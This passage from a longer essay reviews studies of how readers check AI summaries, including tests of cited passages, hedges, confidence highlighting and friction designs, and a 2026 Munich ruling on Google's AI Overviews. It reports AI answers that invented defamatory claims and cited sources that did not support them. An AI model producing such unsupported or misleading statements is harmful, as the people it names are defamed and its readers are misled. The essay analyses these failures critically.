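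The pattern is striking, but the two authors decided for themselves which written explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public when they did. Another pair of reviewers might have classified some explanations differently.

If the argument is right, a link to a whole document is a weak aid, because readers still have to find the evidence in it, which is often the work they wanted the summary to save them. An extracted passage makes a claim much easier to check. Fok and Weld mention such passages as a rare case of a useful explanation, provided that the question is a simple factual one and the source is trustworthy.

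The rule for when checking is worthwhile leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of containing an error that would waste 20 minutes of the reader's time, and a check would catch the error 80% of the time. The check is worthwhile only if it takes less than 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8 minutes, or 48 seconds. A reader can read a paragraph in that time but cannot search a forty-page report.

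A passage can show that a statement is in the source, but no single passage can show that the summary left out nothing important. The maze has a similar limit. If the AI's route hits a wall, there may still be another way through, and if the AI says there is no way through, it has no route to draw.

### A test of three aids

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared a whole document with extracted passages and with a model's explanation. They asked 162 people to judge AI answers about three popular articles on endangered animals. The five answers for each article covered the location of the study, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. About 30% of the answers contained planted errors. For instance, one article reported that feeding predators had cut attacks on the nests of a Scottish bird from 53% to 22%. The false answer gave a 35%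 rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

Each participant had one aid:

- The first group could read and search the whole article as a PDF.
- The second saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer and its topic.
- The third saw a language model's explanation of why the answer was or wasn't correct.

| | Whole article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
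|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 59% |
| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so anyone who looked only at the second row might choose the explanation because it was fastest. But the groups made very different mistakes. The last two rows are estimates from the published averages. If m is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, and 30% of all answers were wrong, then

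share accepted − share judged correctly = 0.3 × (2m − 1)

For the explanation, the difference is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, which gives an m of about 0.59. Irons and colleagues confirm that people given explanations caught significantly fewer errors than either other group.

However, they were just as confident, with average confidence between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 in all three groups. People with explanations also trusted the AI that wrote the answers more than people with the whole article did (5.4 versus 4.1 out of 7), although the answers were of the same quality.

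#### Simple and combined answers

The aid made no significant difference to accuracy when the answer was a single fact, such as where the study took place. When the answer was a list or a summary that drew on several parts of the article, people with the whole article judged significantly more answers correctly than people with the explanation. They also did somewhat better than people with passages, but that difference could have been due to chance.

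People given explanations accepted more of these combined answers than people given the whole article, and people given passages accepted fewer. Irons and colleagues speculate that people rejected an answer when the passages did not contain enough to confirm it. This is plausible because three paragraphs can easily miss one of the four threats in a list. The comparison was exploratory, but it fits the argument about verification, because readers need a passage for each part of a combined answer, whereas one passage can be enough to check a single fact.

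#### How far the results apply

The test was a rather unfair measure of how much explanations help. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but had asked that AI to justify the answer, whether it was right or not. Sometimes it pointed out the error anyway. The researchers also used a small model, gpt-oss-20b, on a low reasoning setting. A stronger model told to look for mistakes would probably have helped people catch more of them.

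Passages may also look better here than they would in ordinary use, because nearly a third of the answers were wrong. If only 5% were wrong and people behaved the same way, those with passages would judge about 84% of answers correctly and those with the whole article about 90%, while someone who accepted every answer without reading would be right 95% of the time. People would probably reject fewer answers if they seldom found an error, and rejecting a right answer may lead only to a second look, while missing an error can do much more harm. But the figures show that an aid can make people too suspicious as well as too trusting.

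The researchers also replaced participants who had hardly opened their aid. The results therefore describe people who look at the evidence, unlike most users of AI search.

### Who checks, and who doesn't

In Yazan and colleagues' study of chatbot answers, 82 of the 199 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened none. Participants were no more likely to open these pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who checked did so out of habit, and hardly anyone checked only the answers that needed it.

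The chatbot's answers included working links, but the linked pages made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. The Google search button right below the chatbot is surely part of the reason. Still, people who wanted to check an answer overwhelmingly preferred to search for themselves. This is sensible if they suspect the chatbot picked sources that agree with it, but it means they seldom saw the evidence behind the answer.

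People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other pages and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Asking a chatbot whether its own answer is right is a poor check, because whatever caused an error the first time may cause it again. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so using the chatbot may have affected that trust.

People who were more familiar with AI terms were no more likely to check, but they were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. They may have been better at judging what they found.

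All these participants had agreed to install software that recorded their browsing, and many others quit the survey when asked to install it. People probably check less when nobody is recording them, and Google users click very few of the sources cited in AI Overviews.

#### A friendly tone

Half of the participants used a chatbot with a warm style. Yazan and colleagues had a model rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. The facts and links stayed the same.

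When the answer was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. The friendly tone did not make people check less, but it seems to have affected which side they took, perhaps when the chatbot and a web page disagreed. Only seven people mentioned the tone when explaining their decisions, and four of those disliked it.

The result is weaker than it sounds because the effect was nearly as large when the chatbot was right, although it narrowly missed statistical significance in that case. A warm tone may just make people more inclined to agree, which helps them when the chatbot is right. The warm tone also did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers people gave when the chatbot was wrong.

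### Checking one AI against another

Yazan and colleagues suggest using a second AI tool to check the first, because people who consulted other AI tools were more accurate. But a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used other AI tools more than usual, so the people who used them may just have been better at this kind of task.

A second tool is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two tools are each wrong 10% of the time, and they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases and both are right in 81%, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 0.01 / 0.82, or about 1.2%. If the second tool repeats half of the first one's errors, both are wrong in 5% of cases and both are right in 85%, so the chance rises to 0.05 / 0.90, or about 5.6%. Agreement still makes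 the answer more reliable, but much less than a reader who assumes independent errors would expect.

AI tools often share errors because they draw on the same web pages. One question in the study asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many web pages describe it as the first. According to Yazan and colleagues, this causes errors in both chatbots and AI search summaries. Some of the summaries wrongly name magpies instead, but someone who had just read "elephants" would at least see that the tools disagree.

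A person who wants an independent check would do better to open the study itself, or a page that cites it.

### What makes a link useful

Some AI answers have no links. When Aral and colleagues ran thousands of searches in 2025, Google's AI answers showed references 92% of the time on most subjects but only 50% on Covid. Where links do exist, the team wants every significant claim to have its own link directly to the supporting passage.

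The evidence mostly supports source links and supporting passages as remedies. A link to the exact passage reduces the effort of checking, and ScholarPhi's links already worked this way. In the test of three aids, people given passages were more than a quarter faster than people given the whole article, without missing more errors. The strongest result comes from the small study of medical notes described earlier, where highlighting the matching passage made readers far more accurate.

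Readers also need the text around the passage, because the next sentence may limit the claim. If the software shows only the first sentence, a careful reader can check that it matches the summary and still be misled. Opening the full document at the highlighted passage avoids this with almost no extra effort. It would also have helped people with the combined answers, whose three paragraphs came without the rest of the article.

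These remedies work only if the cited passage supports the claim. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of language models with web access in which about 30% of even a top system's claims were not supported by the sources it cited. The share was lower for AI Overviews, but readers cannot tell from the link which claims are unsupported. When software cannot find a supporting passage, it should indicate that none was found instead of attaching the nearest match.

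## Uncertainty signals, placement and added effort as remedies

Links and passages help only readers who decide to look at them, and most don't. Other designs are meant to influence that decision by marking uncertain answers, showing the summary after the sources, or making people think before they see the tool's advice. Many experiments on these designs used models that are now several generations old, so they are better evidence of how people react than of how often current tools make errors.

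### What a warning needs to do

To direct readers to the errors, a warning has to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and puts a warning on 20. A good warning might cover 8 of the wrong answers and 12 of the right ones. A warning placed at random would cover about 2 wrong answers and 18 right ones. If a reader spends 2 minutes checking each marked answer and finds 80% of the errors there, the results are as follows:

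| | Good warning | Random warning |
|---|---|---|
| Marked answers that are wrong | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Unmarked answers that are wrong | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Errors found in 40 minutes | 6.4 | 1.6 |

Without any warning, a 2-minute check is worthwhile if an error would waste more than 2 / (0.1 × 0.8) = 25 minutes of the reader's time. The good warning lowers this threshold to about 6 minutes for marked answers and raises it to 100 minutes for unmarked ones, so readers also learn which checks they can safely skip. The random warning should not change the threshold, but a reader who believes in it will trust the 80 unmarked answers too much.

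A tool that gets 10% of its answers wrong could label every answer "10% chance of error". The warning would be perfectly calibrated, but readers still wouldn't know which answers to check. To be useful, a warning also has to discriminate, which means separating right answers from wrong ones.

### "I'm not sure, but"

The simplest warning is a short statement of uncertainty. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to answer with a quick search. Participants could use any resources they liked, and most also saw answers from a fictional "AI System A". The researchers had adapted these answers from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot, and half of them were wrong.

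One group saw plain answers. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group had no AI.

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
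| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |
| Wish to use the system (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | not applicable |

First-person hedges raised accuracy significantly but made people less keen to use the system. General hedges didn't put people off, but their smaller benefit to accuracy could have been due to chance. People without AI were at least as accurate as any other group and took less time, which is not surprising given that half of the AI's answers were wrong.

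The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was right. In an exploratory analysis, they compared people's accuracy on hedged and unhedged answers:

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| General hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

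Even a random hedge helped more when the AI was wrong than it hurt when the AI was right, probably because doubt led some people to check for themselves. In the first-person group, 34% of people reported doing their own internet search for hedged answers, compared with 23% for the others. Someone who searches because of a needless warning will often confirm that the AI was right.

People did not seem to notice that the hedges were uninformative. All three groups with AI gave themselves about 4 out of 5 for understanding what the answers were based on and when they might be wrong. Most people who saw hedges thought the system used them because it could not answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting information.

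Hedges did not clearly change how often people clicked the system's own links. A pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, found that "I'm not sure" raised the share of answers whose source people opened from 30% to 70%. But only six people took part, too few to outweigh the larger experiment.

The exact wording of an answer's opening phrase also affects how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on the answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". "Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" mean almost the same thing, so some of these differences may be chance. Still, people clearly treat "pretty sure" as a much weaker claim than "certain", and a model that uses such phrases loosely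 will mislead them.

### The confidence that readers can't see

When a language model chooses an answer, it gives each option a probability, which researchers can use as a measure of its confidence. Readers normally see only the text, which can hide this confidence. Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants overestimated the accuracy of AI answers, also measured how well the text conveyed this confidence to readers.

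The researchers picked one right answer and one wrong answer at random and measured how often the right one had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities gave 75% to 78% for the three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations gave about 59% to 60%. The probabilities were therefore a much better guide to which answers were wrong than the explanations were.

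In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their real confidence. Readers were more confident in an answer when its wording expressed more certainty. The researchers then simulated a model that reports its confidence accurately by keeping only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence. In these cases, readers' confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

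However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. The questions were difficult, and participants could use only their own knowledge and the model's reply. When they rejected the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help people much if they can't find a better one. Kim's participants could search the web, which probably explains why even random hedges helped them.

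These models are old, but there is still a gap between what a model can detect and what its output conveys to the reader. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often a model was right by repeating the same questions, then trained a simple predictor of that accuracy on the model's internal activity as it answered. The predictor's estimates were well calibrated, even though nobody had prompted the model for its confidence. The model's stated confidence was almost unrelated to this internal signal, but the researchers brought it closer to the model's real accuracy by adjusting the internal activity. A company with access to its model's internals could therefore build a better warning than it would get by prompting the model for its confidence.

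### AI search and colored facts

Highlighting can show which fact is in doubt. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, first measured how much people needed such help. They asked 90 people to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space, measured with the rear seats folded down, relative to its length. Some used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, and others used an ordinary search engine.

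The first four pairs were easy for the AI. The last pair included a Toyota 4Runner, and the AI often gave its cargo space with the seats up.

| | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per choice | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Correct on the first four pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the last pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

On the easy pairs, AI search took half the time with no significant difference in accuracy. Whether the time saved is worth the risk depends on how often the AI errs. If it made such a mistake on 5% of choices, and accuracy were otherwise equal, people would save 1.8 minutes per choice but lose about 2.3 percentage points of accuracy (0.05 × 46). Many people would accept that when comparing cars for fun, but perhaps not when buying one.

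The figure for the 4Runner was suspiciously small for a large car, yet nobody who received it asked for that measurement again. Of the 51 people with AI search, 30 asked only one question about the last pair, and all 30 chose the car that the AI's reply favored.

In a second experiment, all 120 participants used AI search, this time with GPT-3. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements colored red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and green otherwise. A third group saw only the red highlighting. When the AI was likely to be wrong, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw both colors and 53% of those who saw only red. Accuracy on the routine choices was high in all three groups.

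The red highlighting also led people to return to the search tool more often when the AI was wrong. Among people with highlighting who began by asking for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question when the AI was right, and 15 of 31 did so when it was wrong. With plain text, only 2 of 19 did so in either case. The extra questions took some time. People with highlighting also rated the experience slightly lower, at 3.7 or 3.9 instead of 4.2, but the differences in ratings were not statistically significant.

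The experiment tested highlighting under very favorable conditions. The researchers gave the model correct measurements for everything except the first question about the last pair, so the red usually marked real errors and asking again produced the right figure. Outside the laboratory, a model may assign high confidence to a wrong number or repeat a mistake when asked again. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to a reliable signal, but it did not measure how reliable such signals are in ordinary use. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) report the same overall pattern in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, the published version of this work.

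### Showing the summary after the sources

A tool that can't identify which of its statements are doubtful can still change when people see them. *First Impressions*, the September 2026 study of shoppers mentioned earlier, tested the effect of timing with 278 people and four products from Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants read the product description and rated the product from 1 to 5. They then saw either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, rated the product again, and finally saw the other. The researchers varied whether the summary and the reviews were positive or negative, so the two often contradicted each other.

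The summary had much more influence when it came first. The study's regression gives these average changes in how people felt about a product, for people whose previous rating was average:

| | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 points lower | 0.62 points lower |
| Positive summary | 0.30 points higher | 0.16 points higher |

Reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, 77% of ratings changed after people read the reviews and 54% changed after they read the summary. People who start with a misleading summary can therefore still change their minds if they go on to read the reviews, but on a search page many people stop at the summary.

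Negative summaries may have had more influence partly because the product descriptions had already made a good impression, so ratings had more room to fall than to rise.

The study measured opinions, not accuracy, since there is no correct rating for a dog leash. An accurate summary would presumably lose influence when shown second, just as a misleading one would. The study also didn't measure the main drawback of this design, which is that people have to read the sources before they get the summary meant to spare them that reading. Few people would accept that for a long report. Showing two or three short extracts first might be a reasonable compromise, though the experiment did not test it.

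#### Influence that people don't notice

Participants also ranked how helpful the description, the summary and the reviews had been. In about 28% of cases, the summary had changed a person's rating more than the reviews had, but the person ranked the reviews as more helpful. The reverse happened in only about 5% of cases. The researchers conclude that people underestimate how much summaries influence them.

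This is plausible, but finding a text helpful is not quite the same as being influenced by it. Someone may change their rating a lot after reading a first summary, then find the reviews more helpful because their details confirmed the change. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people who call themselves skeptical of AI are protected from its influence.

### Making people think first

Cox, Gould and Cecchinato (2016) argued in *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions* that small obstacles can be useful because they interrupt automatic behavior, although designers usually try to remove anything that slows users down. Doctors already use such obstacles, including checklists and a deliberate pause before settling on a diagnosis.

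Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted this idea to AI advice. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two designs.

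Three of the designs made people think:

- In one, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion.
- In another, they chose an answer first and could change it after seeing the suggestion.
- In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

The simpler designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in one case with a percentage for the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Some people had no AI. The results for finding the right ingredient to remove were as follows:

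| | No AI | Simple designs | Designs that made people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row is an estimate from the two rows above it, based on the AI being right for three-quarters of the meals. Making people think raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong but apparently lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right, so overall accuracy barely changed. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had never seen its suggestion.

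No design differed significantly from the others of its type. Adding the AI's confidence to an explanation had no clear benefit here, and a 30-second wait was not clearly better than a button. A button takes users much less time, so it would be the obvious one to try first.

#### The trade-off with preferences

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design prevents overreliance and how much people like it, but the evidence is weaker than their summary of the study suggests. People who liked or trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. This correlation could arise because trusting people accept more of an AI's suggestions, whatever the design.

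The differences were smaller in the direct comparison. Average trust was 3.72 out of 5 for the designs that made people think and 3.91 for the simple ones, and the desire to use the system often was 3.62 compared with 3.78. Neither difference was significant. People did find the designs that made them think more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64), but no more difficult to work with.

The benefits of added effort were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, the rate of choosing both the best ingredient to remove and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. Among other people it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved about equally at the easier task of finding the ingredient to remove. On hard problems, added effort may therefore do least for the people who are least inclined to think them through.

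The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a larger test of similar designs with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group saw AI advice automatically, one had to click for it, one saw advice that encouraged them to reflect on their decision, and one had no AI. The scenarios tested well-known biases, such as sticking with a bad project because of money already spent. AI could reduce these biases, but its effect depended on the design and the bias, so a design that works for one kind of decision may not work for another.

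### Whether general distrust helps

Many AI products always display a disclaimer that the AI can make mistakes. It applies to every answer, so readers can't use it to decide which ones to check. It could still help people who underestimate how often the AI makes mistakes, if it made them check more.

Warnings did not stop the students in the flight simulator from following false instructions, or the viewers of simplified science videos from becoming overconfident. Neither experiment tested the small disclaimer under a chatbot's answer, which may have even less effect if people see it every day and stop reading it.

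Participants in *First Impressions* were already skeptical of AI summaries but were influenced by them anyway. Because making people more skeptical may not help, the researchers suggest showing them afterwards which source changed their opinion.

A disclaimer might be more effective if it gave an error rate. "AI can make mistakes" is true whether the rate is one in ten or one in ten thousand. In the refund example, checking became worthwhile at one in forty, so a reader who learned that the true rate was one in twenty would have a reason to check.

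#### The price of lowering all trust

Even an effective disclaimer would make people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones. It would help on average only if the AI were wrong often enough, by the earlier break-even reasoning.

The random hedges in Kim's experiment are a good test because they lowered trust in right and wrong answers alike. First-person hedges lowered scores by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised them by 8.4 when it was wrong, so the losses and gains cancel out at an error rate of 3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4), or about 26%. This break-even rate is about 43% for general hedges and about 21% for the designs that made people think. All three are well above the error rates that researchers have found for current AI answers to ordinary questions.

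If 10% of answers are wrong, adding a first-person hedge to a randomly chosen answer would lower accuracy by about 2 points on average (0.1 × 8.4 − 0.9 × 3.0). The general wording would lower it by about 9.

These figures rest on small differences, and another comparison from the same experiment is more favorable. The group that saw first-person hedges was more accurate than the group that saw plain answers when the AI was wrong, and no less accurate when it was right. They did better even on wrong answers that carried no hedge (43.6% compared with 33.0%), perhaps because seeing some hedges made them more careful throughout. If that effect is real, occasional hedges could help even with a fairly accurate AI. But these participants answered only eight questions, and the AI got four of them wrong. After a month of hedged answers that were nearly always right, they would probably start to ignore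 the hedges.

Lowering trust in all answers equally is most useful when people can check them easily and a missed error would be serious. A nurse looking up a dose might reasonably accept many needless checks to catch one mistake. For most everyday questions, a warning on a few well-chosen answers is better.

### Why firms might not use these designs

One objection is that companies have little reason to adopt designs that users like less, and some of the evidence supports this. First-person hedges, the only wording that clearly improved accuracy, also made people less willing to use the system. Users also can't reward a company for preventing errors they don't notice. In the last task, more than half of the people with AI search chose the wrong car, yet they rated their results as reliable as people with ordinary search rated theirs.

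Online shops may have another reason to leave summaries as they are. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports on research in which AI summaries made people more willing to buy. *First Impressions* points out that a shop may also want to soften negative summaries, since these influenced people most.

The objection is weaker for highlighting, which more than doubled accuracy when the AI was wrong and did not make people like the tool significantly less. If the signal is good, highlighting also doesn't interrupt users most of the time, whereas a 30-second wait delays every user on every question. But a bad signal would mark correct facts in red, which would make the product look worse without making it safer.

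Companies sometimes add warnings under pressure, as Apple did for its news summaries. But a notice shown when people switch a feature on is one of the easiest responses for a company to make, and it doesn't show them which headlines are doubtful.

Customers who bear the consequences of mistakes have more reason to ask for a better design. A hospital that buys a summary tool for its doctors bears much of the harm from a missed error, and it can compare designs before signing a contract. Someone using a free search engine usually can't make that comparison, and may never learn that the answer was wrong.

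## The Munich ruling on who must check an AI Overview

Companies may have little commercial reason to adopt designs that users like less, but a court can give them a legal reason to do so. In May 2026, a court in Munich had to decide whether Google was responsible for a false AI Overview or could leave readers to check it themselves.

### A publisher mistaken for a scam

The judgment, LG München I (2026), concerns a publishing house with an online shop and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. In January 2026, when people typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed the features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps and demands for money that customers had already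 paid, and ended with advice on what to do.

Google's AI had mixed up the publishers with other companies. None of the pages it linked to connected the publishers to those companies. The first source it listed, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers.

Opening that article might not have corrected a reader's mistake, because the Overview also claimed that the business often changed its name to make itself harder to trace. A reader who believed this could easily have taken an unfamiliar name in the article as confirmation.

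The publishers' lawyers complained on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 still produced similar text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. Eventually the Overviews changed, and the new ones included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

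On May 28, the court issued a temporary injunction prohibiting Google from repeating eight claims about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court did not award damages because the publishers had asked only for an injunction.

### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

German courts usually hold a search engine company responsible for other people's pages only after someone has told the company about an obvious violation of the law. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, justified this on the grounds that people could hardly use the web without search engines, and that the companies cannot reasonably check every page their search engines find.

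LG München I decided that neither reason applies to an AI Overview. Ordinary links already make the web usable, so the Overview is a convenience. Google can also compare an Overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone who wrote them.

The court classed the text as Google's own statement because the AI had evaluated the results in its own words, arranged them under its own headings and, above all, added claims that none of the sources made. Because the owners of the linked websites had never made those claims, the publishers had nobody but Google to sue. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, people would have no adequate remedy against a false Overview that took some work to disprove.

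### The argument that users can check

Google argued that it does not adopt an Overview's content as its own, because sensible users can see from the links that the Overview is based on other people's pages. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users can compare the Overview with those pages and know not to trust AI-generated information blindly.

The court held that people are normally responsible for what they state, even if others could disprove it with further research. It accepted that users may be able to check an AI Overview, and may even know that they should, but this did not change its conclusion. German courts already apply the same rule to newspapers. Someone who reads only the front page may take a headline at face value if it makes sense by itself, and the publisher cannot escape liability by correcting the impression on an inside page. The Overview was also complete in itself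 and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link.

This reasoning comes from press law, not from research on how people use search engines, but it fits Pew's finding that people rarely click the sources an Overview cites. The point about missing hints is probably the easiest for Google to address, by displaying a more prominent disclaimer. But a disclaimer might not change the result, because the invented connection would still be missing from the sources and the court's remark about usefulness would still apply.

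Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) also objects to Google's argument because an invented claim comes with no link, so readers cannot easily check it. The problem was worse in this case because the Overviews linked to an article about somebody else.

### The appeal and the other German cases

Google announced in June that it would appeal. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google told Reuters the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way AI Overviews display web content. Google also said that the overwhelming majority of Overviews are accurate. Other research supports this, but overall accuracy does little to answer the complaint of a company that Google has wrongly linked to a scam.

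The ruling was not yet final when it was reported, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). No higher court appears to have decided the appeal by early December 2026. Under German procedure, appeals over temporary injunctions cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, so this dispute could get there only through a full trial.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) notes that a higher court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law in May and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That case may reach the Federal Court before the Munich one. Vetrugno also cites decisions from Frankfurt and Hamburg and concludes that German courts are converging on holding providers responsible.

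That conclusion goes too far. The Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false Overview could be unlawful, but it dismissed the claim because the Overview was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled in Google's favor.

In LG Berlin II (2026), a company in a perfume and cosmetics group objected to AI texts that recommended cheaper imitations of its perfumes, called "scent twins", and linked to the sellers. The court held that users understand such texts as a way of finding information on other websites, not as Google's own advertising.

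The two courts seem to have imagined different readers, one who takes the answer at face value and one who recognizes it as a summary of other people's pages. But *KI Flash* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm SKW Schwarz, points out that the rulings don't necessarily conflict. In the Berlin case, every statement was backed by a link to a matching search result, whereas the Overviews in the Munich case contained invented claims. The Berlin court also had to decide a narrower question of trademark law: whether Google had used the perfume names to promote its own goods or services.

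### Accurate sentences that leave a false impression

The Munich ruling protects the companies an AI Overview describes and benefits the Overview's readers only indirectly. A summary that overstates how well a drug works may mislead a patient, but nobody could bring the same claim over it because it damages nobody's reputation.

The ruling offers little help against an Overview in which each sentence is accurate, even to a company with a reputation to defend. True statements of fact are usually lawful under German law. The publishers also asked the court to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. LG München I refused because neither Overview made that claim. At most, readers might draw that conclusion themselves.

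German law recognizes claims made "between the lines", but only if they are factual and readers can hardly avoid inferring them from the text. The court explained that writers would otherwise have to anticipate and rule out every conclusion a reader might draw. This is a good reason for caution in free speech law. The limit also means that the ruling doesn't cover the typical illusion of clarity, because readers mistakenly feel better informed than they are, and the text contains no claim about how well informed they are.

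### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses this mistake, though for other kinds of software. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it.

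A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself such a product, as some medical devices are. It can also be high-risk because it is intended for use in a listed area, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing, migration or the courts. General web search is not on the list, so an ordinary AI Overview is unlikely to count as high-risk, even if someone uses it when deciding whom to hire.

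Article 14 also assumes that an organization has appointed someone to oversee the system, a role that a person searching Google at home does not have. The same kind of summary could be covered in other settings, such as a tool that evaluates job applicants or helps judges research the law, although the Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work and do not profile people.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for the listed uses in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect less than a week earlier postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for regulated products.

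Awareness alone will probably not achieve much. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid could be wrong but still followed most of its false instructions, and 20 hours of AI training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan. The Act's design requirements could matter more if they lead companies to show the evidence beside each claim or to ask for a person's own judgment first.

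The Act did not help the Munich publishers. The court noted that the Act gives people in their position only the right to complain to a regulator, in addition to any other rights they have.

### Who is better placed to check

The best argument for making readers responsible is that only they know what they will use an answer for. Someone who is just curious about a company can accept a risk of error that an investor should not, and Google cannot tell the two apart. If it had to make every Overview safe for the investor, everyone else might get fewer or less useful answers.

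But readers have little reason to check a claim that mainly hurts someone else. A reader who wrongly believes that a publisher's shop is a scam buys a magazine elsewhere and loses almost nothing, so by the earlier rule even 2 minutes of checking would not be worthwhile. The publisher loses the sale, and many such lost sales can add up to a large loss even though each reader acts sensibly.

Checking by readers also duplicates work. If 500 people see the same Overview and each spends 2 minutes on the links, they spend almost 17 hours on a check that one reviewer could do once. A single review saves less time for rare searches, where only a handful of people may see a given text, so Google would need software for most of the work. That seems feasible, since Xu and colleagues used a language model to compare Overviews with their cited pages, and it nearly always agreed with human checkers. Such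 software would miss some errors, as readers do.

#### Whether liability would remove useful summaries

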